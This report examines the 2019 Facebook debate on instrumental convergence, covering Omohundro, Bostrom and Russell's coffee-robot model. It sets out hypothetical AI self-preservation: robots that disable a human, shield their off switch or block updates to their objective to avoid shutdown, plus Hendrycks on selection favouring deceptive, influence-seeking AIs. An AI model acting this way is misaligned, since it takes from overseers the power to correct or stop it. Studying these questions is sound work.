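# The 2019 debate between LeCun, Zador, Russell and Bengio on whether AI would seek power

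## The op-ed, the Facebook thread and the idea in dispute

In late September 2019 several prominent AI researchers and a neuroscientist argued on Facebook about whether advanced AI systems would try to protect themselves and gain power even if nobody designed them to. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought the danger was remote and easy to guard against. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought it followed from the way engineers ordinarily build AI. Yoshua Bengio, like LeCun a pioneer of deep learning, summarised both positions and tried to work out where they disagreed. The argument centred on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find many of the same things useful for achieving them, such as staying switched on.

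### The exchange

On 26 September 2019 Scientific American's blog network published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun. They argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, evolution gave some animals this drive, and machines would lack it because they never evolved. LeCun then linked to the op-ed in a public Facebook post and quoted two sentences from it.

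A commenter named Elliot Olds objected that the people most worried about AI did not rely on any such built-in drive. In their view, Olds wrote, power and survival help with almost any ultimate goal. Olds gave the example of a generally intelligent AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. It would resist shutdown because it could then no longer earn, and it would try to become more powerful so that it could earn more. Olds expected this "unless we do something special to counteract this", and complained of never having seen LeCun address the point directly. Zador and LeCun had not addressed it in the op-ed either. They had treated the idea that a clever machine will do whatever it must to survive as a convention of science fiction.

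Russell supported Olds with a small mathematical model of a robot that earns reward only for fetching coffee. The robot has no emotions or survival instinct, but its best strategy includes disabling a human who might switch it off. He wrote, "This point cannot be addressed because it's a simple mathematical observation."

In a separate comment, Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point, and most of the debate took place under that comment. LeCun first restated the argument in his own words, said he understood it, and gave five reasons why he thought designers could easily prevent the behaviour. He wrote that it would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them bad objectives with no safeguards. Zador agreed with most of this, while Russell agreed with very little, and the argument widened from coffee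 robots to social media, oil companies and the law.

### The participants

LeCun was also a professor of computer science at New York University. He, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. This method of training large layered networks of simple computing units underlies most modern AI. Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, a machine learning institute in Montréal.

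The other two main speakers came from different fields. Russell had written one of the most widely used AI textbooks, and his argument in the thread draws more on the general theory of rational decisions than on anything specific to neural networks. Zador was a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. He had spent most of his career mapping the circuits of living brains but had started out with artificial neural networks, according to the laboratory's *Understanding the animal brain could help robots wash your dishes*. So the speakers did not take sides by field. LeCun wrote the op-ed with Zador, while Bengio, who worked in LeCun's field and had shared a prize with him, would not dismiss Russell's worry.

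Francesca Rossi and Richard Mallah also made substantial contributions. Rossi, a computer scientist who worked on AI ethics at IBM, asked why anyone would build a machine that could kill people without also giving it priorities that ruled out killing them. She called value alignment, the task of making an AI system's objectives match what people want, a still-open research challenge. Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, answered that there were too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that commercial pressure would push companies to sell AI before it was safe enough.

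### Objectives, rewards and policies

The speakers did not explain their technical terms. An objective function is the quantity that engineers build or train an AI system to maximise or minimise. Russell gave two examples in the thread. Software that selects content for a social media feed may maximise clicks, and software that labels photographs may minimise total error. A safeguard term is a part that designers add to an objective function to penalise harmful behaviour. Much of LeCun's case depends on how easily designers could write such terms.

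In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the objective takes the form of reward, a number that the system receives after each action and tries to accumulate. The usual mathematical model of this situation is the Markov decision process, the "MDP" of Russell's comment. An MDP consists of

- a set of states in which the world can be;
- a set of actions open to the agent;
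- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.

The word "Markov" signals that these chances depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that earns the highest expected total reward:

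E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states, a₀, a₁, a₂ the actions taken in them, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (In problems that are certain to end, γ can equal 1.)

Under this definition, a policy is optimal only for a particular MDP. If the rewards or probabilities change, a different policy may be optimal. Zador asked who said that switching off the human was the optimal solution. He had in mind the real world, where humans retaliate. Russell replied that it was optimal in the MDP as he had defined it. Switching off the human could be optimal in that MDP but not in the real world.

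The other is that an agent can have reason to avoid a state that isn't in its reward function. Russell's coffee robot gets no reward for surviving. But no action leads from "switched off" to "coffee delivered", so the transition probabilities alone give the robot a reason to stay on. Philosophers would call delivering the coffee the robot's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, and staying on an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because it helps with the coffee. Zador and LeCun had written about survival as a final goal, an instinct that someone would have to build in, while Olds and Russell were talking about it as an instrumental goal.

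### The instrumental convergence thesis

Russell attributed the objection to "Omohundro and others". The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had set it out in *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted online in November 2007 and published in a conference volume in February 2008. Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals may still do harm, because certain "drives" will appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design. He reasoned that a system that seeks goals will tend to model its own workings and improve them. As it improves itself, it will come to represent its goals as a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, and to act roughly as economists assume a rational agent acts. Almost any such system, he argued, will then protect its utility function from modification, protect itself from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

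Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and Olds's comment contains nearly the same proviso. This makes the idea more compatible with LeCun's position than the heated thread suggests, because someone who expects engineers to counteract the tendency agrees with what Omohundro wanted designers to do. The remaining disagreement is about how difficult that is and whether people will manage it in time.

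The name "instrumental convergence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he proposed that several instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged (which he called goal-content integrity), improving one's own intelligence, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

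Bostrom argued that an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future has a reason to preserve itself, because in many scenarios it can make success more likely if it still exists later. He agreed with Zador and LeCun that an artificial agent need not value its own survival for its own sake, but added that it would still care about survival "instrumentally to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions. For software, he thought goal-content integrity was more basic than self-preservation, since a program that can copy itself may lose little when one copy disappears, provided that the other copies have the same goals.

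Bostrom qualified the thesis in ways that popular versions often omit. An agent that can't easily acquire resources may not find more of them worth the effort. He conceded that nobody yet fully understood how strategic considerations would change the conclusion for agents facing rivals of similar power. He also held that the thesis predicts which instrumental values an agent will pursue, but not what it will do to pursue them.

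He also disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge like hunger. Most people file a tax return each year to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to do it. The op-ed is about urges, which Zador and LeCun associated with testosterone, while Omohundro's paper is about actions taken, like filing a tax return, because they are useful. Readers who already knew Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments could fairly feel that the op-ed had failed to address them.

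The two camps had agreed from the start that intelligence does not determine an agent's goals. Bostrom opened the same paper with a warning against reading human motives into machines, and in it he defended what he called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. Zador and LeCun likewise wrote that intelligence supplies the means to a goal, not the goal itself. They found this reassuring because people would choose the goals, while Bostrom found it concerning because an extremely capable agent could care about nothing except the digits of pi.

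### The quarrel before the op-ed

LeCun and Russell had already disagreed about this in the press. In June 2016 Russell published *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* in Scientific American, the magazine whose blog network would later run the op-ed. He called Hollywood's theory of spontaneously evil machines "just silly", and LeCun could have agreed with that. But Russell also argued that a robot whose only instruction was to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. This argument had been provoking people for years. In a January 2016 blog post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro reduced it to the example of a chess program that should avoid being turned off because it can't play chess when it is off. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, but that members of his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, and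 shouted at him.

LeCun told the BBC that nothing like the films *Ex Machina* or *The Terminator* would happen, because nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger, power, reproduction and self-preservation. Russell answered in Maureen Dowd's Vanity Fair article about Elon Musk, which Fortune (2017) recommended that March. He told Dowd that LeCun's view was "simply and mathematically false". He argued that a machine told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so any goal gives it a reason to preserve itself. He added that people had explained this to LeCun in very simple terms.

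The remark still rankled LeCun two and a half years later, when he pasted the passage into the thread as the place "where Stuart calls me stupid". The passage does not contain the word "stupid", though its closing jibe comes close. Russell's 2017 claim was about every goal, while his 2019 claim was about one toy MDP. The 2019 claim is much easier to prove, and it is enough to refute the view that self-preservation can arise only if a designer puts it in. It does not establish the 2017 claim, or even Olds's more cautious "almost any".

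Russell's book *Human Compatible*, written for general readers about how people might keep control of advanced AI, came out on 8 October 2019, twelve days after the op-ed. Its main proposal is that machines should remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour. Russell had already made this proposal in his 2016 article, and he argued for a version of it in his exchange with LeCun in the thread.

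### How the text survives

Most people who know the debate know it from Ben Pace's copy of the comments, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He posted it on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and on its sister site for researchers, the Alignment Forum. The day's listing on GreaterWrong (2019), an alternative interface to LessWrong, dates the post to 4 October 2019. Pace wrote that he had improved the formatting and fixed some typos, and he offered to make changes at the request of anyone he quoted. The debate reached the technology press through his copy within a week. The Next Web thanked Pace for putting it all together in *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019), published on 10 October.

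A second transcription, Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, on a French website, can be used to check Pace's. It includes comments that Pace left out, so whoever compiled it must have had more than Pace's post. In one, LeCun argued that physics limits what intelligence can do. In another, he argued that people could build a second system to disable a superintelligent AI that threatened them. Where the two transcriptions overlap, they differ only in small matters of spelling, punctuation and layout. Pace's is better for following the argument, because the French site omits Rossi and Mallah. Without Rossi's comment, a reader cannot tell whom Russell is quoting when he discusses why anyone would build machines "not aligned to our values".

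Neither version gives the times of individual comments, and some replies appear far from the remarks they answer. The participants also had trouble matching replies to remarks. At one point LeCun told Russell that it was unclear whether Russell was replying to him or to Zador.

LeCun later shared Pace's post on Facebook, and in the discussion that followed, Zador argued with Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Pace's archive does not include that exchange. In this report, "the thread" means the original comments under LeCun's post of the op-ed.

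## The case that AI would have no drive to dominate

Zador and LeCun's argument is about where motives come from. In their Scientific American piece they asked why an intelligent machine would want to take over the world at all, and they traced the fear to human ancestry. Humans descend from often violent primates that used intelligence to win rank and leave more offspring, so people tend to assume that intelligence and ambition go together. Set out in steps, the argument is:

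1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means and not the goal.
2. Animals try to survive because natural selection wired that goal into their nervous systems, even in the simplest organisms. In some species the survival instinct led to a drive to dominate others.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. So an AI system will have no survival instinct, and no drive to dominate, unless someone builds one in.

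Zador and LeCun compared intelligence to horns and sharp claws, which help an animal to fight but don't make it want to. On this view, anyone who fears a takeover has to explain where the machine's motive would come from, because superior intelligence alone wouldn't supply one.

But the conclusion follows only if natural selection and deliberate design are the only ways something can come to protect itself, and Zador and LeCun did not argue that they are. One of their own examples suggests that a machine might also protect itself in order to complete its task. They cited HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as a machine that turns on its crew to preserve itself. In the film, HAL says the mission is too important for the crew to jeopardise.

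Zador and LeCun also argued that fear of a takeover distracts people from likelier dangers. They expected armies to turn AI into weapons, and they cited a prediction that 47 percent of US jobs might eventually disappear. They warned that inequality could grow unless governments changed their tax and spending policies. Even in their worst case, a world war fought by superintelligent robots, the robots would stay under human command. Zador repeated the point about distraction in the thread, though he allowed that "killer robots" might serve as a metaphor for everything frightening about the technology. This claim is separate from the argument about drives, and neither he nor LeCun offered evidence that worrying about one danger makes people neglect the others.

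### Elephants and orangutans

Zador and LeCun drew the evidence in their op-ed from animals. They suggested that humans might associate intelligence with cooperation if humans had evolved from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, although males "occasionally fight" over them.

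The claim about female elephants matches the findings of *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants* (de Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer, 2016). Over six years at a national park in Sri Lanka, observers recorded 75 dominance interactions among females, such as one elephant displacing another at a water source. Observers of female African savannah elephants in Kenya had recorded 264 in far fewer days. The researchers also tested whether the outcomes were transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. They found significant transitivity among the African elephants but not the Asian ones, though older Asian elephants tended to outrank younger ones.

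This supports the view that intelligent animals can live without strict hierarchies. It doesn't show that the difference lies in a built-in drive. Both groups were female, and the two species have similar bodies and diets. De Silva and colleagues put the difference down to resources. The Sri Lankan park gets about 1,510 mm of rain a year and the Kenyan site about 350 mm, and where food is plentiful an elephant can leave a rival instead of contesting the spot. On this account elephants compete for rank where rank gets them something, which is close to what Olds and Russell expected of machines. (The elephants need not reason this out, since evolution could have produced the same pattern.)

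Later work in India suggests the same. In *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour*, Gautam and Vidya (2023) found frequent contests among female Asian elephants on a grassland beside a reservoir, especially between clans. An earlier three-year study of three clans in a neighbouring forest had recorded only one clash between clans. Gautam and Vidya attributed the contests to the grassland's unusually rich patch of food, and thought that crowding might also contribute. Contrary to the theory, contests within clans were no more common where the grass was patchier. Still, the peacefulness of female Asian elephants seems to depend on where they live. Observers may also miss some of their conflicts. A researcher named Chelliah said in Mongabay's *Asian elephant herds lack clear matriarchs, strict hierarchies* (2016) that elephants might establish rank through chemical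 signals or sounds too low for people to hear.

The op-ed is roughly right about female orangutans but understates how aggressive males are. In *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk*, Knott, Scott and colleagues (2019) reported on 7,041 follows of orangutans in a population in Borneo. They recorded 97 incidents of aggression between females, none involving physical contact. But 81% of the males followed for at least five days had wounds inflicted by other orangutans. Males also commonly force females to mate.

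According to *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans*, a dominant male on Sumatra can keep a near-monopoly on mating with a fertile female for weeks. Fights are rarer at Suaq, a Sumatran site with plenty of food, partly because each area usually has an established dominant male. *Active self-treatment of a facial wound with a biologically active plant* reports that when no male at Suaq was clearly dominant, a newly mature male named Rakus got into several fights with other males, apparently while trying to become the dominant one.

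Females can be dangerous too. In *Deadly Orangutan Attack*, Scientific American itself had covered the first lethal attack that researchers had seen among orangutans. A younger female and her male partner attacked an older female for 33 minutes, and the older female died. Anna Marzec, the primatologist who witnessed it, said the younger female had used the male as a "hired gun".

*No More Sneaking Around* recounts that Richard Wrangham and Dale Peterson used the same species, orangutans, to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. Their book *Demonic Males* argues that men inherited a tendency toward violence and dominance from an ancestor shared with other great apes.

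### Testosterone

Zador and LeCun concluded from these animals that dominance-seeking is "more correlated with testosterone than with intelligence". They gave no figure for either correlation.

Some research supports the link between testosterone and dominance. In *Revisiting the Trivers-Willard theory on birth sex ratio bias*, a study of 156 males of a small Malagasy primate, testosterone correlated with an index of dominance at r = 0.67, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. *The costs of dominance* found that higher-ranking wild male chimpanzees also had more testosterone. *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)* reports that males enter musth, a period of heightened sexual competition, after a surge in testosterone and related hormones. Hormones may matter for females too. In *Female rule in lemurs is ancestral and hormonally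 mediated*, Petty and Drea (2015) compared related lemur species and found that females had more male-like hormone profiles in the species where females dominate.

Bonobos fit the claim less well. Sonnweber, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Plasma Testosterone and Androstenedione Levels Follow the Same Sex-Specific Patterns*, measured hormones in the blood of zoo-housed bonobos and chimpanzees. Male bonobos averaged 6.70 nanograms of testosterone per millilitre and females 0.53, compared with 5.84 and 0.40 in chimpanzees. The gap between the sexes is similar in both species, yet adult male chimpanzees generally dominate all the females, while female bonobos share dominance with the males or outrank them.

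Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of female power in bonobos*, used records from six wild communities to study why females have power over males. Males gave way to females in 61% of 1,786 conflicts between the sexes, and the yearly figure for a single community ranged from 18% to 100%. Females had more power where they formed coalitions more often, and 85% of those coalitions targeted males. So a female bonobo with little testosterone can gain power over larger males by finding allies. Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*, compared 121 primate species and found that societies where males win nearly every aggressive encounter with females are rare.

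In humans, testosterone is only weakly linked to aggression. Geniole, Bird and colleagues pooled the results of many studies in *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?* and found that baseline testosterone correlated with aggression at r = 0.054 (95% confidence interval 0.028 to 0.080), which means the two measures share about 0.3% of their variation (r squared). Changes in testosterone correlated more strongly with aggression, at r = 0.108, or 0.162 among men alone. When experimenters gave people testosterone, the estimated effect was 0.046, with a confidence interval that included zero (−0.015 to 0.108). A separate analysis of experiments, *Anabolic-androgenic steroid administration increases self-reported aggression in healthy males*, did find an effect, but it relied on the men's own reports, and some of the experiments used very large doses.

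Aggression is only a rough stand-in for seeking dominance, since people can also gain status by being helpful or generous. Inoue, Burriss and colleagues (2023), in *Testosterone promotes dominance behaviors in the Ultimatum Game after players' status increases*, describe testosterone in humans as promoting whatever behaviour helps a person gain and keep status in a given situation. Competition can also raise testosterone.

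None of these results gives a correlation between dominance and intelligence, so the op-ed's comparison remains unproven. Confirming it would settle little about AI, because it would identify only one cause of dominance in animals, and machines could lack that cause but have a different one.

### Are instrumental goals weak?

In one of his comments in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun wrote that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and asked how else one could explain the lack of domination among non-social animals such as orangutans. In the op-ed, he had said only that an AI system would lack a motive to dominate unless someone installed it. Here he allowed that such a motive could arise from other goals, but predicted that it would be weak.

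The orangutan evidence is a problem for his argument, because male orangutans do dominate one another, and his own op-ed had said that they fight. Even if he had named only the females, their behaviour could have a simpler explanation, which is that they would gain little from dominating others.

A short calculation shows the difference. Suppose that an agent values achieving its final goal at R. It will succeed with probability p if it first takes some helpful step, and with probability q if it doesn't. The step is then worth

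(p − q)R

to the agent, before any costs. This can't exceed R, so an instrumental goal is never worth more than the final goal that it serves, and LeCun is right to that extent. But it can be worth nearly as much. If a robot is almost sure to finish a task while switched on and can't finish it while switched off, p − q is close to 1. For an orangutan that feeds alone, ruling the neighbours may hardly change the chance of finding fruit, so p − q is close to 0. The weakness of an instrumental goal in one setting says little about its strength in another.

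LeCun's other arguments also depend on instrumental goals influencing what people do. He wrote that societies correct bad behaviour through laws, which give people instrumental subgoals such as "don't steal" because people want to avoid punishment. If fear of punishment can keep most people from stealing, instrumental goals can't be negligible. LeCun did think machines would be much easier to control than people, because engineers can change a machine's objectives directly.

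Alex Turner, an AI researcher who spent the summer of 2019 trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically, later called the whole debate "really, really confused" in his *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*. When a reader asked what was wrong with the orangutan remark, Turner replied that LeCun had claimed too much. Turner accepted that orangutans show some kinds of mind apparently do not prioritise seeking power, and that this is some evidence that power-seeking is less common among minds in general. But it does not follow that instrumental goals are weak, because orangutans might behave differently if they were far more capable, or engineers might find it hard to build a machine that thinks like one.

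Turner then offered a better version of LeCun's argument. Some animals, such as humans, seem to have power-seeking drives, and others, such as orangutans, do not. So it is possible to design agents of some intelligence that don't seek power, and because people will be trying to do so, there is no clear reason on this argument to expect the result to resemble humans more than orangutans. Turner saw a weakness in this version too, since it places every mind on a single scale between the two species, and it is unclear where a personal computer would go. Another commenter argued that if male orangutans fight and sometimes kill even though the species is unusually docile, power-seeking may be hard to get rid of.

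The improved argument makes the best use of the animal evidence. It supports the claim that a capable agent could lack ambitions, which Russell had no need to deny. But the evidence doesn't show how likely engineers are to build such an agent, because orangutans' brains weren't trained to maximise an objective.

### From "not evolved" to "not self-preserving"

Turner also found a logical slip in the line printed under the op-ed's headline, which says that AI never needed to evolve and "so" did not develop the survival instinct. That evolution produces survival instincts does not imply that things which did not evolve lack them. Rain makes a street wet, but a street can be wet on a dry day because a pipe has burst. (Turner called the error affirming the consequent. Its usual name is denying the antecedent.)

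Zador and LeCun could repair the argument by adding that only evolution or a designer produces self-preserving behaviour, but their own remark about the simplest organisms makes that claim harder to defend. A worm can't work out that it must stay alive in order to eat, so natural selection had to give it reflexes that keep it alive. A machine that can predict the consequences of its actions might not need such reflexes, because it could work out that staying switched on is useful.

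Training is another possible source. The op-ed describes intelligence as serving "whatever goals we set for it", which implies that engineers write a goal into the machine. In a note he later added to the review, Turner objected to this assumption, including in his own earlier work. He argued that reward adjusts a system's internal workings during training rather than specifying its goals, and that the resulting tendencies may differ from those the engineers intended. The objection also applies to Russell's example, in which the coffee robot pursues exactly what its reward function describes. Systems trained on human writing could also pick up habits of self-preservation that evolved in humans.

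Designers may also choose to build drives in. LeCun later proposed a design for autonomous machines guided by a built-in "intrinsic cost", and he predicted that such machines would "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions". The critique *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence"* argues that several components of that cost work directly against keeping the machine controllable. Someone who accepts every premise of the op-ed could share this worry, since its conclusion makes an exception for drives that people build in.

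### Could selection act on AI?

The premise that AI did not go through natural selection is true of the past, but Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that it may not stay true. Natural selection can happen without genes or sex, as long as individuals vary, later individuals inherit traits from earlier ones, and some variants spread better than others. AI systems could meet all three conditions, because developers produce many different systems, base new ones on those that worked, and abandon the rest.

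Hendrycks expected competition between companies and between armies to determine which AI systems spread. An organisation that hands more decisions to its AI systems, with fewer restrictions, may outperform a more cautious rival, and others will then copy it or lose ground. Over many rounds, the systems best at getting themselves adopted and kept in use would spread, including by deception or by gaining influence over people. Self-preserving machines could therefore become common even if no engineer wanted to build one. Hendrycks thought people could resist this process by designing AI systems' motivations carefully, restricting what the systems can do and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

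The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this kind of selection looks more like domestication than like evolution in the wild. Dog breeders also select among variants, and they have produced mostly friendly, obedient animals because they wanted those traits. Developers and customers likewise choose AI systems for a purpose, and they may prefer docile ones even in a ruthless market. But Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that selection could well make AI systems selfish and dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

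Their reply weakens the claim that competition alone will breed a drive to survive, but domestication works only on traits that breeders can recognise. Breeders soon find out which dogs bite, whereas developers who select AI systems for good behaviour in tests may favour both safe systems and systems that merely behave well when tested. Companies may also knowingly pay for risky traits, such as persistence in the face of obstacles, because they make a system more useful.

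## The case that self-preservation follows from almost any goal

Hendrycks's argument about selection depends on many generations of AI systems and competition between the organisations that build them, but Russell's applies even to one robot with one task. He held that a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on a goal will act to stay on whenever being off would set the goal back. To prove it, he described a toy Markov decision process in the comments collected in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He gave no figures, but the model is simple enough to work through with example numbers.

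### The coffee robot in numbers

Suppose that the robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else. With probability p, a human will switch it off before it gets there. The robot also has a button that disables the human, and the button always works and costs nothing to press. The robot can

- leave the human alone, for an expected reward of (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p;
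- disable the human first, for an expected reward of 1.

Pressing the button that disables the human raises the robot's chance of delivering the coffee by p, the probability that the human would otherwise switch it off. If the human switches the robot off on one errand in a million, the expected gain is only a millionth of a coffee, but the optimal policy still includes pressing the button. This is why Russell can describe the probability as "however small". The calculation includes no term for fear, ambition or an instinct to survive.

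The robot makes the same choice if the reward is R instead of 1, because it then compares R(1 − p) with R. The same is true if fetching coffee is replaced by any other task that the robot can complete only while it is on. How many goals are like this in a more complex world is a harder question, which mathematicians took up later.

Russell left some assumptions unstated. He wrote that the robot will "necessarily" press the button, which is true only if pressing it takes no time. If pressing it delays the coffee by one step, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ, then disabling the human is worth γ and leaving the human alone is worth 1 − p, where p is the probability that the human switches the robot off. The robot therefore gains by disabling the human only if p is greater than 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, the robot leaves alone a human who switches it off less than once in a hundred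 errands.

The robot also has to know about the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists ignorance among the proposed remedies, since an agent that can't learn that people might shut it down won't resist. That ignorance seems hard to arrange in a machine that understands the world well.

Zador's and LeCun's objections fit into the same model, because each of them changes one of its assumptions:

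| Change to the model | Leave the human alone | Interfere | Interfering pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Russell) | 1 − p | 1 | p is above 0 |
| Attacking the human fails with probability q (Zador) | 1 − p | 1 − q | q is below p |
| The robot shields its off switch instead (Zador) | 1 − p | 1 | p is above 0 |
| The objective has a penalty c for disabling humans (LeCun) | 1 − p | 1 − c | c is below p |
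| The robot has already delivered the coffee (LeCun) | 1 | 1 | never |

### Retaliation and the forcefield

Zador pointed out that attacking people is risky because they might retaliate or build "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robot. Suppose the human would switch the robot off on one errand in a hundred, and one attack in five would fail and prevent the delivery. The robot should then leave the human alone, because that gives it a 99% chance of delivering the coffee, compared with 80% if it attacks.

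So a machine will fight to stay on only if it has a reason to and is likely to win. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, allow for exceptions of this kind to instrumental convergence, especially where other agents react to what an agent is like. Their example is an agent that changes its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to make deals with it.

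But q falls as machines become more capable, and a machine that expected q to fall could behave well until it did. The comparison with p is also least reassuring when people most need the switch. Once they have decided that a robot is dangerous and are on their way to turn it off, p is close to 1. The robot then has almost nothing to lose, so even an attack that fails nine times in ten has a higher expected reward than not attacking.

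Zador also suggested that an omnipotent robot would have endless ways to survive without killing anybody, such as putting "an impenetrable forcefield" around its off switch. He concluded that killing all humans would be optimal in almost no scenarios. In the model, a perfect forcefield is worth 1, the same as disabling the human, so any small penalty for violence would make the forcefield the better choice. Zador was right about this, although Russell had written only about disabling one human.

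Russell answered that a robot nobody can turn off is another outcome people like him want to prevent. Putting up the forcefield hurts nobody, but afterwards people can't stop the robot whatever else it does. If the worry is about losing control and not about violence in particular, the forcefield is an example of the problem.

### "2+2" and "X+Y=4"

Russell responded sarcastically to the retaliation argument, thanking Zador for showing that 2+2 doesn't make 4 because replacing a 2 with a 3 would give a different answer. Russell thought the optimal policy followed from the MDP, just as a sum follows from its terms, and that Zador had changed the MDP.

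Zador replied that a better analogy was finding an X and a Y such that X + Y = 4. He compared the killer coffee robot to X = 642 and Y = −638, which solves the equation but isn't "a particularly natural or likely or good solution". He thought people focus on killing because it is one of their own default solutions, and that it is not especially common in nature.

Russell and Zador disagreed about which model fits the world. Russell had shown that a goal can lead a machine to preserve itself even if it has no survival instinct, and no fact about retaliation can refute that. Zador wanted to know how often this would happen with real machines among real people. The answer depends on quantities like p and q, which neither of them estimated.

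Zador's analogy also supports Russell's case more than Zador intended. Infinitely many pairs of numbers solve X+Y=4, but they all have the same sum. Likewise, in every strategy Zador listed for an omnipotent robot, the robot stays on whether people like it or not. Zador's argument is stronger for a weak robot, whose best policy may be to leave both the human and the switch alone.

### A penalty in the objective

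LeCun wrote that the behaviour was "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective", and compared a machine without them to a car without brakes. If the designers subtract c from the reward whenever the robot disables someone, disabling is worth 1 − c, and the robot refrains as long as c is greater than p. Since p can't exceed 1, any penalty above 1 is enough, so LeCun is right about the case of one robot fetching one cup of coffee.

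The penalty has to grow with the stakes. If the robot is due to make a thousand deliveries and switching it off now would cancel them all, c must exceed 1,000p. Designers can easily meet this condition by choosing a very large c. The forcefield is harder to deal with, because a penalty for disabling humans doesn't apply to it. The robot can still gain by shielding the switch, so the designers need a second penalty for shields, and perhaps a third for hiding from the human. Mallah had this sort of difficulty in mind when he told Rossi that there were too many caveats to add one by one.

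Designers could instead reward the robot for accepting shutdown. If it gets b when the human switches it off, leaving the human alone is worth 1 − p + pb. If b is below 1, the robot still does better by disabling the human. If b is above 1, it does better when it is switched off than when it delivers the coffee, so it has a reason to provoke the human into pressing the switch. It is indifferent only when b is exactly 1. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed this kind of compensation in 2010 and called it "utility indifference".

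*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tested a simple version of this idea and found it brittle. The agent let people shut it down if avoiding the off switch left it even slightly worse off, but avoided the switch if doing so brought a slight benefit. Carey thought the second case was just as realistic, since the agent might find another use for the switch's parts.

### After the coffee arrives

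The first of LeCun's five points was that once the robot has brought the coffee, "its self-preservation instinct disappears" and its owner can turn it off. The last row of the table supports this, since the robot has already collected its reward and loses nothing by being off. Self-preservation as an instrumental goal ends with the task, whereas an animal, for which survival is a final goal, still fears death after it has eaten. This is a good reason to give machines tasks that end.

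Even if the robot has no reason to keep running after it delivers the coffee, that doesn't help the human in Russell's model, who reaches for the switch while the robot is still on its way. People usually want to stop a machine because of what it is doing now, and a human whom the robot disables on the way to the kitchen may still be disabled after the coffee is served. Some tasks, such as Olds's example of making as much money as possible on the stock market, never end. Even after finishing a task, the robot can have a small reason to keep running. If it thinks there is one chance in a thousand that it brought the wrong cup, staying on to check is worth up to 0.001 if success is worth 1, and a strict maximiser would stay on even for that.

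### The standard model

When Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values, Russell answered that people do it "all the time". His main concern was what he called the standard model of AI, in which engineers assume that the objective is fixed and known, then build a machine to optimise it. He thought nearly all AI systems were built this way, and he extended the criticism to social media platforms and fossil-fuel companies.

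The coffee robot is a standard-model machine. Its reward function fully defines its objective, so it can learn nothing about that objective from a human who reaches for the switch, and the human is only an obstacle. The same is true of a human who wants to change the objective. If people replace "fetch the coffee" with "water the plants" before the robot arrives, it delivers no coffee, which by its present objective is as bad as being off. LeCun wanted people to update objectives whenever they found problems, but a capable standard-model machine would have a reason to prevent the update as well as the shutdown.

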